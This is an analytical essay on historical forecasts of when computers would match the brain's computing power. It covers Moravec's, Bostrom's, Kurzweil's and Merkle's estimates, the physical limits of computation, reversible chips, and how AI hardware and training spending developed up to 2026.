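Ordinary computers erase information constantly. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of adding 2 and 2. The answer, 4, could also have come from 1 and 3, so a computer that keeps only the answer loses information about the inputs. Moving a bit, by contrast, requires no minimum amount of energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, an online essay, compares moving a bit to a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

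Real chips need far more energy than the minimum. The essay is a reply to Jacob Cannell, who had argued that a reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), more than 50 times kT ln 2, because heat would otherwise flip it too often. According to the essay, a computer could recover most of this energy when it erases the bit. Cannell answered that conventional computers turn all of it into heat, and that recovering it would require reversible computing, which almost nobody was working on. His figure is therefore more useful than kT ln 2 for chips like today's, but it isn't a law of physics.

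Cooling a computer doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, the erasure itself takes 75 times less energy than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator uses 74 joules to pump each joule of heat back out into the room, so the total is the same. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that uses about five times the minimum energy to flip at roughly this temperature. Refrigeration takes away much of its claimed millionfold advantage over existing chips.

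### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer avoids the minimum by never erasing anything. Landauer thought this was impractical, because the machine would have to record every step and soon run out of memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that the computer could avoid this problem by running a calculation forwards, copying the answer, and then running the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to the starting state without erasing it. This takes twice as long, and in 1989 Bennett found ways to save time by using some extra memory.

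The circuits also have to waste very little energy. A conventional chip changes its voltages abruptly, which produces heat even when no information is lost. In a 1993 paper, Merkle described two kinds of reversible electronic logic. One extended existing transistor circuits, and the other moved small packets of electric charge. The second kind's energy losses could in principle approach zero as the computer ran more slowly.

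Rod logic has the same property. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* estimates that the reversible part of Drexler's design loses about 0.003 kT per gate per cycle, less than 1/200 of the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. His registers still erase bits, however. If each of the 10,000 registers erased one bit per cycle, together they would produce about 29 nanowatts of heat, more than twice as much as the million gates.

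Reversible chips must run slowly to keep energy losses low. Hannah Earley, who co-founded the reversible-computing company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its energy use to a quarter, so two slow chips can do the work of one fast chip for half the power. By the same rule, cutting the power a hundredfold takes a hundred chips, each running at a hundredth of the speed. This arrangement suits the parallel calculations of neural networks, but it saves money only if electricity and cooling cost much more than the chips. The forecasters measured computing per dollar of hardware, and by that measure the hundred slow chips are a hundred times worse. Reversible computing was therefore unlikely to keep the price curve going unless chips became extremely cheap.

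### Merkle's desktop machine

Merkle made his most ambitious prediction in his 1989 article on the brain's energy use. He predicted that "with a mature nanotechnology" a desktop computer could perform 10^25 gate operations a second and would have abilities equivalent to a billion to a trillion people. He got this range by dividing 10^25 by his upper and lower estimates of the brain's operations per second, 10^16 and 10^13. Merkle gave no date for this machine. For the near future he pointed to the TF-1, a conventional electronic computer that IBM was building and expected to run at 10^12 FLOP/s in 1991.

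The table shows how much power the desktop machine would use, depending on the energy each gate operation turns into heat.

| Energy per gate operation | Joules | Power at 10^25 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell's figure for a reliable conventional bit | 1.6 × 10^-19 | 1.6 million watts |
| Erasing one bit at the physical minimum | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 29,000 watts |
| Rod logic, by Merkle's 1989 figure | 10^-21 | 10,000 watts |
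| Drexler's example computer, including registers | 6 × 10^-23 | 600 watts |

A machine that erased a bit at every gate operation would produce as much heat as about fifteen electric heaters, even if each erasure released only the theoretical minimum of heat. Some conventional designs might erase only one bit for every ten gate operations, which would reduce the power to 2,900 watts. That is still a lot for a desktop computer, and no known conventional chip comes close to that minimum. With Cannell's more realistic figure, the machine would need a small power station, so a desktop computer of this speed is plausible only if it is mostly reversible.

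Merkle knew this. Two months before the article appeared, he asked an online nanotechnology group whether anyone knew of a device that lost less energy than rod logic, and noted that any such device would have to be fully reversible (*Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10**-24 joules*; Merkle, 1989). He compared rod logic with a superconducting switch proposed by the physicist Konstantin Likharev. The switch would lose a thousandth as much energy per operation, but it was 20 times slower and had to be kept at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Merkle thought that most of the difference would disappear if both ran at the same speed and temperature.

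Size wouldn't be an obstacle on Drexler's figures. Ten billion of his computers would supply 10^25 gate operations a second and take up less than a cubic millimetre, though they would have to be spread out to keep cool.

The comparison with people is less convincing, because Merkle's brain estimates count signals at synapses or additions of continuous quantities, while a NAND gate combines only two bits. Adding two 8-bit numbers takes about 70 NAND gates. If one such addition is equivalent to one of Merkle's brain operations, the machine would have the computing power of between 14 million and 14 billion people. Even the lower figure would be extraordinary, so this correction matters less than whether anyone can build the machine and write software for it. Merkle made his claim conditional on both, and expected both to happen eventually.

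### Ultimate limits and quantum computers

In 1999 the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated a much higher limit, based on the energy a computer contains instead of the energy it turns into heat. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a certain minimum time to change from one state to a clearly different one. This gives:

**maximum operations per second = 2E ÷ πħ**

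Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as energy, E = mc^2 gives 9 × 10^16 joules, and the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each has less energy and runs more slowly.

Merkle's machine is 25 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's limit, so the limit doesn't rule the machine out, but it also gives almost no reason to think that anyone can build it. Lloyd stressed that engineers might never reach the limits he calculated, and noted that nearly all the energy in a real computer is locked up in the mass of its particles. He also called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". Lloyd's limit is about 122 doublings above Moravec's brain estimate, so physics alone would allow yearly doubling to continue for more than a century, but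 whether it does depends on engineering and money.

Quantum computers appeared in the forecasts as another way to go far beyond ordinary machines. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both. A group of qubits can hold a combination of all its possible values, and each operation acts on all of them together. But reading the result gives only one value, so the programmer has to make the wrong answers cancel out and the right ones reinforce each other. By 1998 researchers had worked out how to do this for a few tasks, such as factoring numbers and searching for encryption keys.

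The quantum computers of the time had three or four qubits. Moravec thought that one with a thousand or more could solve problems far beyond any conceivable ordinary computer. This claim is about particular problems, so it can't be converted into MIPS per $1,000 and added to his price chart. Quantum computers would matter more to the forecasts if the brain depended on quantum effects, as the mathematician Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff had suggested. Bostrom considered this implausible and assumed it was false.

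### What engineers had built by 2026

Ordinary silicon transistors shrank much further than the warnings of the 1990s suggested. Moravec had expected single-electron devices to work at room temperature at about 10 nanometres. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that in June 2026 IBM announced a silicon technology with transistor features smaller than the width of a DNA strand, which is about 2.5 nanometres. The technology fits almost 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, and IBM expects it could reach the market within five years.

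Bostrom's list of refinements held up better than the more exotic proposals. Manufacturers now draw the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, use the 300-millimetre wafers he mentioned, and spread work over many processors. Kurzweil was partly right about three-dimensional chips. Makers of AI chips already stack memory in layers, and IBM's new technology stacks transistors on top of each other. But this hasn't restored the old pace of miniaturisation. IBM's new technology is nearly twice as dense as the one it announced in 2021, whereas doubling every two years would have made it almost six times as dense.

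Nanotube circuits are much further behind. Researchers built the first computer made of nanotube transistors in 2013. Earlier nanotube circuits were separate components, such as adders, according to the researchers' paper as quoted in the mailing-list post *Carbon nanotube computer*. None could run a stored program, which Intel's first microprocessor could do in 1971. In 2019 a group at MIT made a nanotube processor with about 14,000 transistors, around a millionth as many as a leading graphics chip of the time.

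A group at MIT built reversible computing prototypes in the 1990s, but the prototypes didn't save energy in practice, and companies saw little reason to fund an alternative while conventional chips were improving exponentially. Michael Frank, who worked on the prototypes as a doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine that the idea sounded crazy to industry. He now works at Vaire, which tested a reversible chip called Ice River in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

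Vaire's 30 per cent energy saving is an advance on the 1990s prototypes, but it is small compared with what the theory allows and is worth only half a doubling in efficiency. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the chip's data rate as 500 million cycles a second. Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, that the chip's logic consisted of simple shift registers and adders. In April 2026 Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, still described the company's work as a proof of concept. Vaire says on its website that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

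Developers have trained every leading AI model on GPUs and similar chips, rather than on molecular, nanotube, reversible or quantum hardware. These chips use conventional silicon transistors and constantly erase bits.

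## From a brain estimate to a predicted year

Bostrom took his lower estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^14 ops, from Moravec. Yet he expected hardware that fast as early as 2004, while Moravec expected it in about 2025. They differed mostly because Bostrom calculated when the world's fastest supercomputer would reach that speed, and Moravec when a $1,000 computer would. Both dates were for hardware alone, although later accounts have sometimes treated dates like these as predictions of human-level AI.

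### Bostrom's dates

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer was just over six doublings short of 10^14 ops. The formula therefore gives the start of 2004 if speed doubles every 12 months and the start of 2007 if it doubles every 18. Bostrom published a slightly more cautious range of 2004 to 2008.

His upper estimate of 10^17 ops is 16 doublings away, which gives about 2014 or 2022, but he published 2015 and 2024. Those years closely fit his unrounded product of 2.5 × 10^17, which is 17.3 doublings away. He probably rounded the brain estimate for the reader but calculated the dates from the exact product.

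In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) used a doubling time of two years, which he called conservative, and still expected supercomputers to reach 10^17 ops before 2019. But he put the best machine of the time at about 10^13 ops, and doubling every two years from there takes until about 2027. The earlier date works only if the calculation starts from Blue Gene, which IBM was planning and expected to exceed 10^15 ops in around 2005. According to a postscript to his first paper, the fastest computer in October 2005 was IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10^14 ops. Starting from that speed, the same calculation gives 2023.

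### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS was 17.6 doublings above the 500 MIPS available to AI programs in 1998. They would reach it in 2016, 2024 or 2033 if their computing power doubled every 12, 18 or 24 months, respectively.

But $1,000 may not have bought 500 MIPS in 1997. If it bought 100, the target was 20 doublings away, and the three dates become 2017, 2027 and 2037.

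Moravec wrote that at "the present rate" suitable computers would appear in the 2020s, and that home computers would have the power before 2030. He had just said that computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months, which gives 2016 or 2017 from either starting point. A date in the 2020s implies a doubling time closer to 18 months. His published date was therefore much more cautious than the trend he reported for the late 1990s, and this caution mattered because growth in computing per dollar later slowed.

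In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil did assume yearly doubling, starting from $2,000 worth of neural-network chips that did 2 billion calculations a second in 1997. After 23 doublings, in 2020, the speed would be roughly 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, his estimate for the brain. The formula he fitted to 49 machines two years later predicts slightly slower progress, reaching the same speed for $1,000 in late 2023.

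### How errors move the date

The next table shows the year in which a machine that starts at 500 MIPS in 1998 reaches various brain estimates.

| Brain estimate (ops) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 10^14 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10^15 | 2019 | 2029 | 2040 |
| 10^17 | 2026 | 2039 | 2053 |

A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by about three years if the doubling time is 12 months and about seven if it is 24. Changing the doubling time from 12 to 24 months moves the date for an estimate of 10^14 by 17 years or more. To get a better date, a forecaster in 1998 should therefore have spent more time studying the price of computers than refining the brain estimate based on the retina.

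The forecasters' estimates of the brain's computing power, however, differed by much more than a factor of ten. Going from 10^13 to 10^17 takes 13 doublings, which is 13 years at the fastest rate and 27 at the slowest. Errors in the brain estimate and the growth rate also compound. If computing power doubles every 2 to 2.5 years, the rate measured for graphics chips since 2006, a tenfold error about the brain shifts the predicted year by seven or eight years instead of three.

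The choice of machine matters about as much. At the same price per operation, $10 million buys 10,000 times as much computing as $1,000. Computing per dollar must double about 13 times before $1,000 buys what $10 million did, so at one doubling every 18 months, forecasters who agree about the brain and the price of computing can still publish dates about 20 years apart.

### The hardware date and the AI date

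The table below lists the forecasts, with the year for human-equivalent hardware and the year for human-level AI in separate columns.

| Forecast | Brain estimate (ops) | Machine assumed | Year for the hardware | Year for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 | none for this machine |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 | 2028 to 2038 |
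| Merkle, 1989 | 10^13 to 10^16 | none | "soon" | none |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | none | none | none | 2020 to 2070 (Turing test) |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower | 10^14 | fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | by 2033 (superintelligence), as a case to consider |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper | 10^17 | fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | the same |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s, about 2025 | 2038 to 2050 |
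| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | personal computer | 2020 | 2029 (Turing test) |

Between *Mind Children* and *Robot*, Moravec's date for human-level robots moved later, while his date for enough computing power moved earlier. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer said that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and were still forty years away, much like fusion power. Moravec replied that the hardware had come closer, and that the charts in the two books showed the date for enough computing power moving from 2030 in *Mind Children* to about 2025 in *Robot*.

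Between the books, he raised his brain estimate tenfold. At one doubling every 18 months, that alone should have delayed the hardware by five years, to about 2035. By his reckoning, faster growth in the 1990s had therefore brought the date forward by about ten years.

The interviewer was right about the other date, however. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998) says that the first book scheduled humanlike performance for 2028, forty years later, and that the new one again allows forty years, until 2038. Moravec said in the interview that he had "become conservative in my old age" and had allowed ten years for each of four generations of robots. He thought younger developers might finish in less than 30 years, which would be before 2028. The preface describes the schedule as probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run.

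His other dates from the 1990s are also well after the hardware date. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, included in Elon University's collection of old predictions, he expected robots as smart as people by 2040. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, from the same year, he thought robots would surpass humanity in about fifty years. His 1998 paper says that at the present rate machines will cover even the highest human skills within half a century. *Rise of the Robots*, from 1999, predicts that machines with 10^14 instructions a second will start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. Moravec therefore expected human-level AI perhaps 10 to 25 years after affordable hardware.

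In his abstract, Bostrom says he will outline the case for superhuman AI in the first third of the century, which readers could easily take as his prediction. In a 2008 postscript he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that one could also make a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent. The essay of 2000 says, with similar caution, that human-level AI might well appear within fifty years and that nobody has good reason to dismiss the possibility.

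### What *Mind Children* predicted

The best-known confusion between the two kinds of date concerns Moravec's first book. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) wrote a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec of 1988 projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". The date then spread to a blog post, reproduced in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Hans Moravec*, that summarises the dialogue and attributes to Moravec a prediction of human-level AI by 2010.

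In the comments on the dialogue, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. He quoted the sentence he thought it came from. In it, Moravec says that if improvement continues at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer will reach the 10 teraops (10^13 ops) "required for a humanlike computer" before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer will do so by 2030. Christiano took the surrounding text to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between those years, with wide error bars.

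After skimming Moravec's book, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, thought that the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68 referred to human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer. Another commenter had taken it to mean human-level machines by 2028. The closest Kokotajlo found to a date for AI itself was a passage on page 70 about the robot that will work alongside people "in half a century", or about 2038. Moravec expects this robot to reason astonishingly better than a human and to have roughly human abilities in perception and movement.

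The essayist Gwern Branwen also defended Moravec, arguing that he had said only when cheap hardware would arrive, not how long it would take to turn it into powerful systems. But Branwen was describing the 1998 paper. Yudkowsky replied that the paper came ten years after the 1988 book, and that Moravec might have revised his argument after watching his earlier prediction become less likely. That is a fair point about the evidence, though Moravec's published dates don't support the suspicion. His hardware date moved closer between 1988 and 1998, and the 1988 book never gave 2010 as his date for AI.

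Accounts of the book written long before the dispute don't give 2010 either. The publisher's description mentions human equivalence within forty years. In notes from August 1995, preserved in biblio-excerptise's *Mind Children*, a reader gives the prediction as humanlike robots by 2038 and complains that "we are nowhere close to that".

Moravec didn't use the supercomputer date as his date for AI because, as he recalled in 2004, even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely by the mid-1980s. He instead plotted the falling cost of computing to find when a much cheaper machine would be powerful enough. The year 2010 does appear in his work as a date for truly smart machines, but in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, ten years before *Mind Children*.

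*Mind Children* is therefore best read as predicting enough computing power for human-level AI in a supercomputer before 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030, with human-level machines arriving between about 2028 and 2038. Yudkowsky's example depends on the predicted year, though his wider case against the method doesn't.

Moravec's recollections differ from the book on the computer's price. The preface to *Robot* and the 2004 note both say that *Mind Children* had assumed a $10,000 computer, but the sentence Christiano quoted says $1,000. In that sentence, the price falls by a factor of 10,000 in 20 years, which implies that computing per dollar doubles every 18 months. At that pace, a $10,000 machine would have been powerful enough in about 2025, five years before a $1,000 one.

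In the dialogue, the imaginary Moravec says that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. That would be true if computing power per dollar doubled every year. By the same arithmetic, the shift is ten years at the pace the book implies.

### When supercomputers passed the estimates

Supercomputers reached the brain estimates on schedule or early. Bostrom put the fastest machine at about 10^13 ops in 2000, and Moravec wrote that several exceeded that speed by the early 2000s. The *Mind Children* forecast also set a price, which machines met early. According to Moravec, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 ops. A footnote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* says that Moravec "just about nailed this part" and gives the actual year as 2008, but by these accounts it happened several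 years before that, so his forecast was too cautious by more than the footnote implies.

By October 2005, Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14, and Bostrom noted that computers had exceeded Moravec's brain estimate of 10^14. This was within Bostrom's predicted range of 2004 to 2008. The record speed had doubled about every 12 to 13 months since December 1997, close to the faster of the two doubling rates he had assumed.

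Later records come from the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic on a standard test. China's Tianhe-2 was the first machine on the list to pass Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16, with 3.4 × 10^16 in June 2013. The American Summit was the first to pass 10^17, with 1.2 × 10^17 in June 2018, within Bostrom's range of 2015 to 2024. Japan's Fugaku passed his unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17 within the same range, reaching 4.2 × 10^17 in June 2020.

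From December 1997 to June 2018, the supercomputer speed record doubled about every 15 months, midway between Bostrom's two doubling times. Computing per dollar grew more slowly for much of this period, so some of the increase probably came from governments paying for bigger machines. Bostrom had assumed only that the fastest supercomputer would keep getting faster, so the extra spending helped his forecast but not Moravec's.

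### When $1,000 machines passed them

For cheap machines, the answer depends on which operations count, as these advertised peak speeds show:

- **10^13 ops at 32 bits.** Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card that cost $699 in March 2017, was rated at 1.1 × 10^13. The card needs a computer around it, but Microsoft's Xbox Series X games console, a complete machine that cost $499 in November 2020, was rated at 1.2 × 10^13.
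- **10^14 ops at 16 bits.** Nvidia's RTX 3080, which cost $699 in September 2020, was rated at about 1.2 × 10^14 with its tensor cores.
- **10^14 ops at 32 bits.** Nvidia's RTX 5080, which cost $999 in January 2025, was rated at only 5.6 × 10^13. At one doubling every 2.5 years, cards at this price would pass 10^14 in early 2027.

The *Mind Children* forecast of 10^13 ops for $1,000 by 2030 came true about ten years early, measured in 32-bit arithmetic. Moravec was too pessimistic by this count, although *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions drafted with the help of AI, calls the forecast "remarkably accurate". For the 10^14 of his second book, the possible dates run from 2020 to about 2027, a range that includes the 2025 on his chart.

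Moravec's forecast does much worse if MIPS is read strictly as millions of instructions per second. A desktop processor with 16 cores that run at 6 billion cycles a second, each completing four instructions per cycle, does about 4 × 10^11 instructions a second. That is 25 times too slow for Moravec's first estimate and 250 times too slow for his second. His date holds up only if a brain-like program can run mostly as parallel arithmetic on a graphics chip.

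Kurzweil's date was too early by any of these measures. By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 of AI chips at the end of 2025 did about 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations a second, about 1/220 of the 2 × 10^16 he expected by 2020. Counting 4-bit operations instead would raise that figure roughly fourfold. At the recent pace of one doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 16-bit operations a second in about 2039. The formula he published in 2001 was even further off, giving about 10^17 for the end of 2025, more than a thousand times the measured figure.

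| Speed (ops) | Fastest supercomputer | $1,000 of graphics or AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | about 2000 | by 2017 at 32 bits |
| 10^14 | by 2005 | by 2020 at 16 bits, about 2027 at 32 bits (projected) |
| 2 × 10^16 | 2013 at 64 bits | about 2039 at 16 bits (projected) |
| 10^17 | 2018 at 64 bits | about 2043 at 16 bits (projected) |

The delay between the two columns is also longer than the forecasters' doubling times suggested. At 32 bits, a graphics card reached 10^13 ops about 17 years after the fastest supercomputer did, and the delay for 10^14 will have been about 22 years. For 2 × 10^16, the projected delay is 26 years, even with 16-bit operations on the cheap machine. As growth in computing per dollar slows, it matters more whether AI researchers have to wait for a cheap computer or can get funding for an expensive one.

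## Who would pay for the machine

Moravec and Bostrom both doubted that anyone would soon pay to use one of the fastest supercomputers for AI. They were right until the early 2010s, but by 2026 individual companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on computing for AI.

### The $1,000 threshold

In 1998 Moravec thought the biggest supercomputers of 2008 would be more than powerful enough to mimic a human mind, but that scientists would need them for simulations no other machine could run. In his view, humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, and he suggested a price of about $1,000 for the "brain".

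The $1,000 price is much stricter than the principle behind it requires. Moravec sketched a model in March 1998 in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year. A $100,000 computer that replaced such a person would pay for itself in a year, ignoring running costs. Raising the threshold from $1,000 to $100,000 removes 6.6 doublings, which would have moved his hardware date from about 2025 to between 2015 and 2018. The lower price suits a household robot better, and he expected robots for ordinary buyers to become the main market for AI.

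Thirty years of history also supported him. In a passage Bostrom quotes, Moravec says AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations at the end of that decade. Their budgets shrank about as fast as computing got cheaper, so the computing power available to their programs stayed at around 1 MIPS.

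A few AI applications ran on the largest computers throughout. Oil companies used them to analyse seismic data, and intelligence agencies to analyse satellite images, because the results were worth the cost. Computer makers lent their best machines to chess programs for the publicity. Moravec treated these as exceptions, but they suggest that AI gets the largest computers wherever the return justifies the cost.

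Bostrom's lag of up to ten years also implies a budget. Ten years is 6.7 to 10 doublings at his two rates, so he was assuming that AI researchers would have between a hundredth and a thousandth of the money spent on the best supercomputer. The government's newest machines cost $85 million to $94 million, which implies roughly $100,000 to $1 million for AI. He added that the lag would be shorter if funding agencies came to appreciate what human-level AI could do. In a postscript of August 2000, he wrote that the relevant measure was how much computing "say, 100 million dollars" would buy.

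### Villa's question

In the peer commentary that Hanson opened, David Villa asked in April 1998 why $20 million, Moravec's price for a supercomputer, was too much. He argued that physicists spent far more to test one particle theory against another, and that a humanlike machine would settle whether such a thing was possible, which serious thinkers like Penrose still doubted. He added that if a $20 million machine came close to human intelligence, one costing $30 million or $40 million might exceed it and could help design better and cheaper machines.

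Moravec said the investment would have to be "in the hundreds of millions of dollars at least", since whoever bought the computer would also have to keep it supplied with work. Too few people saw a need for AI or believed it would pay off. He compared AI with atomic physics before the Second World War, which had little support until the bomb made governments take notice. Governments had spent heavily on AI in the 1960s, for automatic translation and managing nuclear war, but computers were then so far below the required power that even this money wasn't enough to reach it.

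He also preferred working steadily towards AI "around 2020" to campaigning for a crash programme that might bring it a few years sooner, because computing power grows exponentially with time but only in proportion to spending.

This is sensible advice for one researcher, who loses little by waiting. It works less well for a company with competitors, because a lead of even two or three years could win it the market. Villa's second reason has since become part of a company's business plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, examines the document that the AI company Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. He concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

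Moravec expected private money to arrive eventually. He told Villa that if household and industrial robots took off in the next decade, market forces would produce investment "dwarfing any government program". Private investment did reach that scale, but software attracted it rather than robots.

### Fewer researchers with bigger computers

Hanson also questioned the assumption that progress depends on how much computing each researcher has. If it does, he asked, why not fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest? Moravec replied that confiscating the equipment of 99 per cent of AI sites would give the remaining 1 per cent a hundred times as much computing each, "about a seven year advantage", but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that the remaining sites would still be ahead.

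Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as if a few researchers were given 100 teraops overnight. He then built a small model with a total budget of $200 million a year. In the model, a researcher and a basic workstation with full support each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation does 100 MIPS in year 1, and AI needs 100 million MIPS. Computing power is proportional to spending, and its cost halves every year.

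| Researchers | Computing for each, compared with a workstation | Year of full AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 times | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times | 14 |

The gain from firing people would be slightly larger than in the model, because Moravec divided only the computers among those who remained. If they also spent the saved salaries on hardware, each of the last three dates would be up to a year earlier.

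Each date also requires the remaining researchers to make all the necessary discoveries in time. Moravec thought AI would come from a great deal of trial and error, as natural intelligence had, and that many of the useful steps would depend on luck. Because "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", he didn't believe that ten people could make the discoveries in time.

Hanson replied that the model left this out. It needed a production function, a formula that gives the rate of successful trials for any combination of researchers and computing power. One could then calculate the best way to divide the money, given the number of trials required and a forecast of hardware prices. Without such a function, the model had an absurd consequence. If adding researchers never became less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day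 the hardware became cheap enough.

The objection is serious because the answer depends entirely on the missing formula. If the number of trials is proportional to the total computing in use, moving computers from one researcher to another changes nothing. But if a trial is informative only when it runs on a machine above a certain size, pooling helps a lot, and a thousand researchers with workstations may learn almost nothing. Moravec's table is based on an extreme version of the second case, in which the size of each machine alone determines the date as long as the researchers keep up.

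*The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a 2024 study whose results Epoch AI summarises, found that hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing the models it examined and research staff 29 to 49 per cent. That is close to Moravec's even split, but R&D World quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that computing costs his team far more than its employees do. Companies came to spend this much on computing by enormously increasing the total budget, which Moravec had fixed at $200 million a year, rather than by firing researchers.

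### Spending from 2012 to 2026

For well over a decade, hardly anyone bought a supercomputer to build a mind. The closest project was Blue Brain, which IBM and a Swiss institute launched in 2005. According to Bostrom's postscript of that year, it was to run on a computer performing 2.3 × 10^13 operations per second, more than twice the estimate for the brain in *Mind Children*. But the project's purpose was neuroscience, and it used all that computing power to simulate a single column of 10,000 neurons in detail.

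In 2012, researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current boom in neural networks, on two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each. AI researchers were then still working with hardware budgets close to Moravec's $1,000.

The cost of training then rose quickly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates for the most expensive training run to date, in 2023 dollars. The record was under $1 million in 2016 and had reached hundreds of millions by July 2026, about ten times the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The estimates include only energy and the share of the hardware's price that the run used up, and they don't cover every model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected higher costs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites his statement that a single run would cost close to $1 billion in 2024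 and up to $10 billion within two more years.

A single training run is also only part of what a company spends. Denain and Wu explain that before the run that produces a named model, the company pays for experiments, artificial training data and models that it never releases. It then has to pay to serve its customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

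Much of this money pays for data centres that other companies own. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the biggest data-centre operators were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and about half due by the end of 2030.

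Bostrom's lag shrank as AI research got more money. His ten years was about right for his lower estimate of 10^14 operations a second. Blue Gene/L passed that speed in 2005, and in 2016 Nvidia introduced the DGX-1, a $129,000 computer for AI research that did 1.7 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second. For his upper estimate of 10^17, the lag was about two years. Summit reached that speed in 2018, and in 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a machine with 10,000 graphics processors, which at the V100's speed would do about 10^18 16-bit operations a second.

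### One model, many copies

Moravec compared the price of a machine with the cost of one person. But a company can train a model once and copy it many times, so everyone who uses a copy shares the cost of training. A $20 million training machine adds $20 to the price of each of a million copies. Moravec's comparison would be right if each machine had to learn everything for itself, as a person does.

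Moravec wrote in his 1998 paper that big computers at the factory, perhaps supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, would process large sets of training examples and that the results would be copied into huge numbers of robots with modest processors. At the same price per operation, the factory computer for a robot with a $1,000 brain would cost $1 million. If a million customers each contributed $1,000 towards training, the factory could spend $1 billion. Moravec never used this reasoning to reconsider who might pay for a supercomputer, even though it appears in the same paper as the $1,000 threshold.

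Bostrom missed the same connection. He wrote that one AI could gain another's skill at once by loading its program or connection strengths, but he used this only to argue that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI. He also expected "enormous economic payoffs" from every step towards human-level AI. Together these points suggest companies would pay for large machines well before AI reached human level, as they did. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Investors also pay for what the companies can't yet afford, because of revenue on this scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes planned data centres that cost far more than the laboratories' profits.

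The copies cost money to run, however, and Moravec's comparison with wages still applies to that cost. According to R&D World, Uber apparently used up a year's AI budget in four months and now limits each employee to $1,500 of AI a month. But customers share computers in a data centre, so they can pay for only the minutes they use instead of each buying a machine that sits idle most of the time.

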